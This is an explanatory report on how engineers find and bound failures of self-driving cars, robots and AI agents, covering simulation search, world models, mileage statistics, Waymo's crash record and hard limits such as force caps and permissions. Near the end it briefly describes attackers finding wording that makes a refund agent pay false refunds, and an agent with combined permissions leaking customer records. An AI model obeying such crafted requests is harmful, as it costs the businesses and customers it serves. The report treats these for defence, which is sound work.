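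Adaptive stress testing can find unexpected sequences of ordinary events but not unexpected kinds of events, because a simulator varies only the factors its developers included. No amount of searching in this simulator would have produced a pickup truck towed backwards at an angle. The score also doesn't account for fault, so engineers have to separate the collisions that better software could have avoided from those in which the pedestrian walked into the side of the car.

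### Recorded traffic and supervised driving

Real roads present situations that no simulator designer thought of, and production cars already record many of them. Reichenbächer and colleagues, at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, are developing software that turns these recordings into test scenarios. It labels what each vehicle does, such as changing lanes or slowing down, and fits a curve to its movement. These descriptions are small enough that cars might send them wirelessly, and a simulator can replay or vary them. Engineers can then search for patterns, such as a car that cuts in and immediately brakes, and eventually learn how often each one occurs.

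This method finds real combinations of movements that an engineer might not have thought of. But compression discards whatever has no label. If a car changes lanes while a mattress slides off its roof, the stored version may show an ordinary lane change. Keeping the raw images from hard braking and other unusual moments would preserve some of these cases. The recordings also cover only places the cars drive, so a fleet on German motorways provides little information about hospital corridors or even city streets.

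The last search before full service takes place in the real setting. A company starts with a few vehicles on easy routes, with a trained supervisor for each vehicle, and extends the service as problems become rarer. This staged release can reveal conditions that nobody modelled, including the ways people react to the machine.

When a supervisor takes over, the logs also can't show whether the software would have braked in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) notes that the people who record driving data resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so the dangerous moments in the logs mostly end safely. The team can replay such a moment in a simulator without the takeover, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. A small supervised fleet also can't reveal effects of scale, such as thousands of cars requesting help at once, or what people do with an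 empty car, such as hiding in its trunk.

Staged release is cheaper for AI agents than for robots or vehicles. For example, an agent can propose each refund for an employee to approve, and the company can compare its proposals with what the employee would have done. But when the employee rejects a bad refund, the company doesn't learn what the agent would have done next.

### Rare events from learned world models

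A world model is an AI model trained to predict how a scene will develop after a given action, often as video. It could overcome the main limitation of hand-built simulators, because an engineer can ask for an object that nobody has modelled. Waymo (2026) describes a world model that generates both camera and lidar data, including scenes with a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The announcement doesn't compare any of these simulations with real events, and someone still has to think of a condition before the model can simulate it.

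Training on drives that end safely makes these models bad at predicting crashes. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, the view from a car about half a second before each of 100 real collisions. Vista predicted a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In one case, a van vanished from Vista's prediction, so no crash occurred. The researchers trained their own model on accident videos as well as routine driving, and it predicted 86% of the collisions. It also predicted a collision in 8% of uneventful clips from the same video collection.

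They then tested their model and Vista on new recordings from a real van. A person drove the van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart in six trials, and at ten moments in each trial the models chose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy started to cross, the new model chose to brake every time, while Vista did so in 30% of cases. Before the crossing, the new model was right 90% of the time, and all three of its mistakes were choosing to brake too early. The test is useful evidence for one kind of hazard at low speed, but neither model controlled the van.

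Other developers add artificial accidents to the training data. *ReSim* (2025) uses a driving simulator in which cars can behave dangerously, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses both hand-built simulators and video generators. The rare events these models produce will therefore partly reflect what their developers thought to simulate.

For robots, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a much larger real-world check, comparing a world model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot controller. The model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. A developer could use the model to choose between two controllers but not to learn how often either one fails.

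The DeepMind team also searched for unsafe behaviour, using a language model to select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and closed a laptop with scissors in the way when told to close it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. This is good evidence that the method finds real failures. To learn how many it misses, the team would need to rebuild scenes that looked safe in simulation too. The simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared in them from nowhere.

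A world model may be least accurate in unfamiliar conditions, which are the ones this kind of search is meant to find. The model in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) tended to underrate familiar actions and overrate unfamiliar ones. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) report a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real robot evaluations. But *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that such agreement depends on which controllers the researchers tested. It may not hold for a new controller that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

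Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for deciding when a world model's result should count:

- The video looks plausible.
- The predicted scene responds to the machine's actions.
- The developers state the conditions and length of run for which the model is valid, and it rejects inputs outside them.
- The developers can distinguish the simulator's errors from the controller's.
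- Simulated results predict real ones within the stated conditions.

They measured two driving models against the lower levels. The model that produced better-looking video followed the commanded actions less accurately, so realistic images are poor evidence that a simulated test is valid.

Combining world models with adaptive stress testing is also difficult, because the search program must check at every step whether a collision has occurred. A hand-built simulator can provide this information directly. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, examined 163 papers that built world models and found only six whose models let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters during a run. The Wisconsin researchers identified collisions by watching the videos.

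### Readiness for ISO 21448

Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 articles published before 2023 and concluded that no existing technique produced scenarios that met the SOTIF standard's requirements. They took the standard to require scenarios that cover the ODD and foreseeable misuse, and that also help reduce the number of hazardous scenarios.

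Scenarios drawn from recordings were realistic but limited by the data. Programs that optimise a score, as adaptive stress testing does, found hazardous scenarios but concentrated on moving road users. Systematic combination of elements produced a wider range of scenarios but didn't target hazards. Experts couldn't write enough scenarios by hand. Every automated approach left out things that a real road may contain, such as gravel, yellow lane markings or a failed bulb in a traffic light. Birkemeyer and colleagues recommended combining the techniques and developing a way to measure the quality of a set of scenarios regardless of how it was generated.

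Teams can now generate scenarios far more easily than in 2023, for example by asking a world model for gravel or a failed bulb, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes research aimed specifically at unknown hazardous scenarios. There has been less progress on the independent measure. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with operating conditions to define families of scenarios, but leaves it to future work to measure how many of those families a fleet's recordings cover. Teams still seem to lack an agreed way to show that they have enough scenarios.

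### Deciding when to stop

A team without such a measure has to decide when to stop from the search results alone. Suppose a simulation campaign finds 40 new kinds of failure in its first week, 11 in the second, two in the third and none in the fourth. These counts could mean that few kinds are left to find, or that the program has exhausted the factors built into it, in which case it could run for another year and find nothing while hazards remain on the road.

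Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, which runs software on many automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks when it is safe to stop a fuzzing campaign. *STADS* (2018) uses statistics from ecology to estimate the chance that the next input reveals something new, but the estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) calculates how many random tests are needed before further ones add almost nothing. This calculation doesn't apply to searches that use earlier results to choose the next test, such as adaptive stress testing.

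Changing the search method can help a team distinguish between the two explanations. For example, the team can add a factor to the simulator, bring in analysts who haven't seen the earlier results, or take a supervised vehicle to another city. If new findings jump, the earlier decline came from the method. The team can also plant defects in the software and count how many the search finds. Birkemeyer and colleagues suggest this technique, called mutation testing, for judging sets of scenarios. The search is too weak if it misses planted defects, but even finding them all shows only that it can find the kinds of defect someone thought to plant.

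If the remaining hazards are very numerous and each is very rare, the rate of discovery falls to a low level and stays there, with each failure different from the last. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that a company in this position may be unable to afford to find enough of these hazards to be highly confident that its vehicle is safe, even after it has dealt with every hazard it knows about.

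## Estimating how much remains unseen

Even after a thorough search for missing conditions, the company still has to estimate what the search missed. It can estimate how often the system fails in service from any cause, or how often the system will meet a kind of situation that isn't in the company's records. The company can establish an upper limit on the failure rate without identifying the conditions that cause failures, but the most serious failures are so rare that this takes an enormous amount of driving.

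### The distance a fleet must cover without a failure

Suppose failures happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of R per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then e^(−Rn). A fleet with a clean record may still have a rate of R or worse and have been lucky. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below R, the company must drive far enough that such luck would have a probability of only 1 − C:

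e^(−Rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C)/R.

At 95% confidence, the distance a fleet must drive without a failure is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. A company that wants to show fewer than one failure per million miles needs about 3 million miles without a failure. The 95% means that a fleet whose true rate was exactly one failure per million miles would pass this test 5% of the time.

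The best-known use of this formula comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark:

n = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

"Driving to Safety" calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same test for injuries would take just under 4 million miles, because injuries are much more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles driven in the United States.

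A single death raises the fleet's required distance to about 435 million miles, because the probability of at most one death in n miles, e^(−Rn)(1 + Rn), falls to 5% when Rn reaches 4.74. Each further death adds roughly 140 million miles.

| Deaths during the test | Rn at 95% confidence | Miles needed to show fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
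| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

The company should choose its row before the test begins. If it plans for 275 million miles, has one death and then continues to 435 million, it gets two chances to pass. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Measuring a rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles for a fleet as safe as human drivers. A safer fleet would have to drive even further before 96 deaths occurred.

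### What Waymo's record can establish

No fleet could cover these distances in 2016, but the shortest is now within reach. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported a total of 170.7 million through December 2025, so it drove about 100 million miles in the next six months.

Over the whole distance, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If the benchmark is right, 3 crashes are consistent with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so any serious doubt must be about whether the comparison is fair.

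Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and doesn't publish a separate count. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) counts two fatal crashes in roughly the first 127 million miles and says Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, after an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light (Understanding AI, *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*). In the second, in Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind, another car then struck the motorcycle, and the rider died (Understanding AI, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*).

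Waymo's figures also limit how many other fatal crashes there could have been by June 2026. Its percentages for each city imply that two of the three serious crashes were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. If both known fatal crashes are among the three, at most one other was fatal. This limit doesn't cover crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or for which the company had not yet obtained a police report. The June figures also don't include a death in Dallas in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car struck the man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

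Waymo's fleet has driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed if there were no deaths. But its cars have been involved in two fatal crashes with one death in each, which raises the requirement to 578 million. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the fleet's death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the benchmark. The record therefore can't establish that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and the company says it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths alone.

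The record also can't establish that the vehicles' death rate is higher than the American average. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher whom Zipper interviewed, divided the 127 million miles by two deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the American average of about one per 80 million. But two deaths in that distance are consistent with a true rate anywhere between one per 18 million miles and one per 500 million.

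Raifman's comparison also counts deaths in two different ways. The national figure counts each death once and divides by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a death counts against Waymo whenever one of its cars is involved in the crash. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, according to figures that Waymo cites. If fatal crashes are similar, an average vehicle is involved in one about every 44 million miles, and Waymo's record is better than that. But Waymo has driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, while the national figure includes fast roads. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon and co-author of the catalogue of driving conditions, told Zipper that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would reach that total in eight to nine years.

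The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees with Zipper, based on a serious-injury rate about one-tenth that of human drivers. The evidence for that rate is strong. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars crash less often. But extending the result to deaths assumes that a serious crash is equally likely to be fatal whether Waymo or a human is driving, and three crashes are too few to check that.

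The totals also leave out some harm directly relevant to unforeseen conditions. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The comparison excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo says it excludes such crashes because police data on human drivers also leaves out untouched vehicles. The omission seems to affect few crashes, since only two of the 78 injury or airbag crashes that Understanding AI reviewed were of this kind. In 48 of the others, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

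### One rate for many releases and cities

All of these calculations assume that R stays the same, but Waymo changes its software often and combines the results of every release. A fleet might drive 250 million miles with software that causes 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, then install an update that causes 4 per 100 million and drive another 25 million miles. On average, there would be one death in each period. Two deaths in 275 million miles is a combined rate of 0.73 per 100 million, which is better than the human benchmark, even though the new software's rate is almost four times that benchmark. There is also a 37% chance that no death occurs in the 25 million miles with the new software to warn of the problem.

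Koopman, as quoted by Zipper, proposes to "reset the odometer" after a major update. That would avoid the error but leave very little evidence about deaths. At Waymo's recent pace, a release might drive 50 million miles in three months, and driving that far without a death shows only that the rate is below 6 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly group versions of a technology, and that it evaluates each new release separately before using it. Discarding all the old miles seems too strict, because most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, but counting them all is too generous. The public figures don't show how many should count.

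The mix of roads also changes. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's total mileage rose by 34% in Phoenix and 77% in Los Angeles, and it nearly doubled in Austin. Human drivers have about 0.39 serious crashes per million miles on Waymo's San Francisco routes and 0.10 on its Phoenix routes, so a shift between cities could change the overall rate even if the software stayed the same. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for where its cars drive, which corrects for much of this problem, but not for the time of day. The benchmark also excludes freeways. None of Waymo's main cities has much snow, so its record is weak evidence of how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

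Failures are also not independent when every car runs the same software. In April 2026, the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan, and its cars stopped across the city, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted. A shared fault can cause many crashes in an afternoon after a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of uneventful miles, and the formula does not account for this.

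### The chance that the next case is new

A low failure rate doesn't tell a company how much of the world its cars have yet to meet. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates this from records the company already has. Engineers sort n records into kinds and count f₁, the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The probability that the next record will be of a new kind is then about

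f₁/n.

The reason is that a record whose kind appears only once would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the other records. This is true of f₁ of the n records, so the next record should be a surprise with a probability of about f₁/n.

Suppose a company has 10,000 records of unusual objects in the road, and 120 kinds of object appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next record is of a new kind is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. If the fleet logs 500 unusual objects a day, about six of them will be of a kind not yet in the records.

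The engineers now sort the same records by light and weather too. A kind that appeared once still appears once, but "ladder", which appeared twice, becomes "ladder in daylight" and "ladder at night in rain", with one record each. If 150 kinds split this way, f₁ rises from 120 to 420 and the estimate rises to 4.2%, although nothing on the road has changed.

Sorting the records into finer categories can raise the estimate but never lower it. If the engineers put every record in one category, the estimate is zero, and if they sort by the exact time of each record, it is 100%. A useful division is somewhere between these extremes, and should separate two situations when the car needs to handle them differently. A ladder at night may need its own category because the camera sees it later, but the ladder's colour probably doesn't matter. Choosing the categories takes engineering judgement, so two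 companies can't compare their estimates unless they sort their records in the same way.

The method also assumes that future records will come from the same mix of conditions as past ones, so the estimate doesn't apply to a new city. It gives every surprise the same weight, whether the new object is a paper bag or a child on a sledge.

### Blind-spot mass

A single earlier example may not be enough for a model to handle a situation well. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea from situations with no examples to situations with too few. If P(x) is the probability of meeting state x in use, and N(x) is the number of examples of x in a data set of size n, the blind-spot mass for a threshold τ is

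Bₙ(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with N(x) < τ.

At τ = 1, this is the probability of meeting something with no examples, which f₁/n estimates. At τ = 5, it is the probability of meeting something with fewer than five examples.

Pal and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from wrist sensors, which a model uses to recognise activities such as walking or falling. The main set had 1,674 short stretches of data covering 12 activities, and a second, public set had 1,533 stretches from two people. They also applied it to 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. In both the main wrist set and the hospital set, states with fewer than five examples made up 94.9% of the total. They regard the match between such different fields as evidence that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning in use.

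The evidence is weaker than that because the result depends heavily on how the states are divided. Sorted by activity alone, the main wrist recordings average about 140 examples per state. The 95% figure appears only after a much finer division by sensor tilt and movement intensity. In the public dataset, adding six levels of tilt and three of intensity raised the number of states from 14 to 78, and the blind-spot mass also rose.

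The samples are also small. Among 275 admissions, a diagnosis has to account for almost 2% of patients to reach five examples. The 94.9% figure means that only 14 admissions had a diagnosis with at least five examples, so at most two diagnoses reached that threshold. A large hospital's full records would give a much lower figure with the same codes.

The curves in the paper use plug-in frequencies instead of the Good–Turing estimate. This method sets P(x) equal to the state's share of the sample, so any state missing from the sample gets a probability of zero. At τ = 1 it therefore always gives zero, however much remains unseen. At τ = 5 it counts the records in states with one to four examples, whereas a Good–Turing estimate would also count the records in states with exactly five. The correction could only raise the 95%, so this flaw doesn't exaggerate the result, but the experiments never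 tested the estimate of what was missing.

Even if 95% of the cases a model meets fall in states with too few examples, the model won't necessarily fail 95% of the time. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into accuracy on states with enough examples and accuracy on the rest. A model that is right 98% of the time on the first group and 90% on the second would still be right about 90% of the time overall. Accuracy on rare states depends on how well the model generalises, which counting examples can't measure.

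The measure is more useful for deciding what data to collect next. It shows which states contribute most to the total, and a weighted version can give more importance to states where mistakes do more harm. In one illustration, falls count five times as much as walking. A robot maker could similarly give a child near the gripper more weight than an unfamiliar mug.

### When each repair removes almost nothing

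In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argued that surprises may not become steadily rarer even if a company fixes every one it encounters. His concern is that surprises may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very many kinds of event are each extremely rare but together are fairly common.

Two hypothetical fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once in 100,000 miles. The first faces 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in a million miles, while the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. Both companies successfully fix each kind the first time it appears.

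| | 10 common kinds | 100,000 very rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises per million miles at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Kinds left after 1 million miles | About 4 | About 99,990 |
| Fall in the rate after 1 million miles | 63% | 0.01% |
| Fall in the rate after 5 million miles | 99.3% | 0.05% |
| Distance needed to halve the rate | 0.7 million miles | 6.9 billion miles |

At the start, counting surprises does not distinguish the two fleets. After 5 million miles, the first company has almost finished repairing its defects, while the second has repaired 50, perhaps at great expense, and its cars are about as dangerous as before.

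Counting the kinds of surprise that have appeared only once can help the company tell the two cases apart before it has spent years on repairs. After 50 surprises with no repairs, nearly every kind in the first fleet will have appeared several times, while all 50 in the second will probably be different. The choice of categories also matters, because engineers who describe each event in enough detail will make any fleet look like the second one.

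Koopman's argument is strongest when every surprise needs its own fix, but one change often handles thousands of kinds of surprise. A car that brakes for any solid object in its lane doesn't need separate training on kayaks and sofas, and a model trained on more varied data may improve on many rare cases at once. Many surprises also do no more harm than blocking a lane.

Waymo's December 2025 and June 2026 crash totals both imply about three crashes with serious injury or death. The fleet therefore seems to have driven roughly 100 million more miles without another such crash, although some police reports may still have been outstanding. It continued to encounter unforeseen conditions, including the closed freeway lanes and dark traffic signals. A fleet can thus face a heavy tail of unforeseen conditions and still have a low rate of serious injury, provided that its cars usually respond to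 them harmlessly.

Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which automated vehicles crash or hand over control are routine for human drivers. If he is right, much of the long tail may consist of ordinary scenes that a model handles badly for reasons people can't easily see, and lists of strange events would not include them.

### The curse of rarity

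*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes a related difficulty. Dangerous moments are so rare in driving data that most of the data has almost no information about them. This slows both training and testing. If one clip in a million shows a near-collision, a training batch of 1,000 clips has a 0.1% chance of including one. Nearly all batches therefore teach the model nothing about avoiding collisions, and when a relevant clip does appear, its influence is large and erratic.

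Adding ordinary data helps very little. Kalra and Paddock's 20% precision requires 96 events, and a developer would need about 96 million clips to collect them. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because better driving produces fewer near-collisions to learn from. It is also worse in detailed scenes, where a dangerous event may depend on a combination of positions, speeds and road layout that hardly ever recurs.

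One remedy is to simulate dangerous events more often than they occur in real traffic and then correct for the difference. If a simulator produces sudden cut-ins 1,000 times as often as real traffic does, the developer counts each resulting crash as one-thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is still right on average, but it takes far fewer runs. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that a method of this kind made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

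The correction works only if the developer knows how often cut-ins happen in real traffic. Like adaptive stress testing, the method also can't produce kinds of events that the simulator leaves out, so it only speeds up the measurement of known dangers.

### Using evidence from before the test

The failure-free distance formula does not account for anything the company knew before its cars started driving. This wastes evidence if the company has already run millions of simulated trips and track tests. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge by starting from a degree of belief and updating it with each mile, but the answer then depends on beliefs about rare events, and no one can specify those beliefs in detail.

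Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In the simplest version, the company states only that it has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε, which is below the limit R it wants to prove. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. It puts the favourable share θ exactly at ε and everything else just above R. After n miles without a failure, the company reaches confidence C when

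n = ln[C(1 − θ)/(θ(1 − C))]/(R − ε).

If the limit R is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and the target ε is one-tenth of that, a company that starts out 90% confident of meeting the target needs about 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the limit, compared with 275 million without any prior evidence. A company that starts out 50% confident needs about 300 million, slightly more than with no prior evidence, because the method assumes the worst about the remaining 50% probability.

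The saving depends entirely on the starting confidence, and a company that claimed 95% at the outset wouldn't need to drive at all. The 90% therefore needs justification, and results from a simulator that omits the same conditions as the design team can't provide it. The most persuasive evidence is probably a long record from an earlier release, together with good evidence that the update didn't make the car worse. This gives the old miles some weight without treating them as miles driven by the new software.

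A death can also leave the company with no confidence at all under this method. This happens if the company's statement allows for a rate of zero, because the least favourable assumption is then that all its favourable belief was in a rate of exactly zero, which the death has ruled out. Analysts can prevent this by also stating a lowest believable rate, which is reasonable because no car in traffic can be perfectly safe.

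### Hours and tasks instead of miles

The same formulas apply to robots and AI agents once the operator chooses a suitable unit. A maker of household robots who wants 95% confidence that injuries occur less than once in a million working hours needs about 3 million hours without an injury. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would take just over a year to reach that total, and ten robots would take about a century. In operating experience, most robot makers are closer to the car companies of 2016 than to Waymo. Homes also differ from one another more than lanes do, so hours in one home are weaker evidence about another.

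Software agents build up experience much faster. To show that an agent makes fewer than one wrong payment in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 correct payments in a row, which a busy shop could process within days. But someone has to check each payment, since an error that nobody notices would be counted as a success. The operator can also sort requests into kinds and use f₁/n to estimate how often the agent will receive a request of a new kind.

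Deliberate attacks make these estimates unreliable for agents. The formulas treat the next request as a random draw from the same source as the earlier ones, but fraudsters choose their requests deliberately. Someone who discovers wording that makes an agent issue a false refund will send it again and tell others, so failures can rise from nearly zero to several hundred a day with no change in the software. Thirty thousand correct payments to honest customers provide little evidence of how the agent will respond to that message.

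## Limiting the harm the system can do in any conditions

A shop cannot predict from past experience how its refund agent will handle a new kind of request, but the shop can cap in advance how much money the agent can pay out. The cap works even if nobody foresaw the request and no alarm goes off. Machine designers have long relied on such limits and prefer them to measures that depend on someone noticing a problem.

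The order of preference comes from ISO 12100, the *Safety of machinery* standard, which puts removing the hazard first, guarding against what remains second, and warning people last. For example, using a motor too weak to crush a finger removes a hazard, while a fence or a sensor that cuts the power guards against one. The order reflects how the measures fail. The motor remains too weak to crush a finger, but a guard can break or a worker can take it off, and a warning works only if people read and obey it.

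The order matters even more for unforeseen conditions. Designers can warn only about hazards they know of, and a fence blocks only the ways in that they considered. A motor too weak to crush a finger can't crush one in any conditions, including ones nobody imagined.

### Speed, mass and force

The kinetic energy of a moving machine is E = ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. An arm and its load with a moving mass of 20 kg have 10 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and 2.5 joules at half that speed. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, while halving the mass only halves it. Halving the speed also cuts the stopping distance to a quarter with the same braking force.

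Limiting the arm's speed reduces its output. Suppose the arm takes 10 seconds to pack an item and spends 6 of them moving. At half speed, each item takes 16 seconds, so the arm packs 225 items an hour instead of 360.

Robots that work beside people need force limits as well as speed limits, because an arm that has almost stopped can still crush a hand against a table with the full strength of its motors. The current edition of ISO 10218 (2025), the safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification on shared workspaces. That specification set limits for 12 regions of the body, based on the onset of pain in healthy adults. A robot may press on a trapped hand or chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg, on the abdomen with up to 110 and on the face with up to 65. The limits double for a brief impact where the body part can move away, except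 on the face and skull.

ISO/TS 15066 also converts these forces into speeds. It treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k, which gives a maximum speed of

v = F/√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

F is the force limit, m_H is the effective mass of the body part, and m_R is the robot's effective mass, which is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. For an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load, m_R is 15 kg.

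| Body part | Impact limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |

A robot arm can be allowed to move faster near a hand than near a heavier part of the body, because a hand is light and gets knocked aside. A designer who can't predict which the arm will hit has to use the lower speed. The problem is harder in a home, because the limits are based on adults and a toddler's head may be at the height of an adult's hip.

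Designers can also limit a robot arm's reach. A fixed base or a mechanical stop on a joint keeps the arm out of the space where people walk, whatever its software commands, but the arm then can't fetch anything from that space.

### Stops that work without the AI model

A limit written into the AI model's own software fails if the model fails, so robot makers usually enforce such limits with a separate safety controller. The controller measures speed and force and cuts the motors' power if either is too high. The AI model can request any movement but can't override the controller. The controller is also simple enough for engineers to test far more thoroughly than the model.

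The controller can also use a laser scanner to stop the arm when something comes too close. Designers commonly assume a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. An arm moving towards the person at 1 metre per second covers about 0.3 metres before it stops, so the scanner must trigger the stop at a distance of at least 1.1 metres, plus an allowance for measurement error.

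The scanner doesn't have to recognise what it detects, so it still helps when the AI model misreads the scene. It stops the arm for a person in an unfamiliar costume just as it does for a worker in overalls, but it also stops the arm unnecessarily for an empty trolley. Cutting the power is less suitable for a two-legged robot, which may fall on the person who set off the scanner.

### Harm that needs no speed or force

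A slow, weak robot can still spill boiling water on someone. A litre of water gives off about 250,000 joules as it cools from 100 °C to 40 °C, roughly 100,000 times the kinetic energy of the 20 kg arm at half speed. A force limit also doesn't protect against a knife, because the blade concentrates the force. A gentle push of 20 newtons on a blade edge with an area of 0.02 square centimetres produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, more than three times the highest pressure ISO/TS 15066 allows anywhere on the body.

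A machine can also do harm by standing still. A robot that stops in a doorway during a fire blocks the exit. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a lane of US 101, and another driver swerved around it and crashed.

Each of these hazards needs its own limit. The maker can restrict the robot to closed containers, or keep it away from hot liquids, which rules out most cooking. The maker can also make the robot light enough for a person to push aside, with wheels that turn freely when the power is off. Someone still has to think of each hazard, but not of the conditions that lead to it. This is much easier, because a household robot can harm people in countless situations but only in a few ways, such as burning, cutting, crushing, poisoning or obstructing them.

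### Permissions, caps and approval for AI agents

The operator of an AI agent can follow the same order of measures. Withholding access to an account removes a hazard, and a separate program that checks each request acts as a guard. An instruction in the agent's prompt is closer to a warning label, because it works only if the model follows it. The table shows how the main limits apply to the shop's refund agent.

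| Limit | What it prevents | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Changes to prices or staff records | Help with any request that involves another system |
| Spending caps | Losses above a set amount | Quick payment of large refunds, and of ordinary ones on busy days |
| Reversible actions | Permanent loss, if staff can cancel a refund for 24 hours | Same-day payment |
| A test copy of the real system | Harm to customers during trials | Staff time to maintain the copy |
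| Approval before irreversible steps | Final actions that nobody has checked | Staff time and speed |

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total loss. If a shop's AI agent can refund up to $50 at a time and makes 200 wrong refunds an hour, the shop can lose $10,000 an hour. A daily cap of $1,000 limits the loss to $1,000 for each day until someone notices, so the shop also needs either a cap on the total or a reliable way to detect wrong refunds.

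Employee approval of an AI agent's actions works best when the shop uses it sparingly. If the agent takes 300 actions a day and an employee spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes two and a half hours, and the employee will probably stop reading the requests. If only 5% of the actions are irreversible, approving just those takes seven and a half minutes. But someone has to decide beforehand which actions are irreversible, and some are easy to misjudge. Staff can cancel a refund, for example, but they can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

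Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. An agent allowed to read customer records and open any web page can send those records to an outside website. Removing either permission prevents it from leaking records this way, but the agent may need both to do its job.

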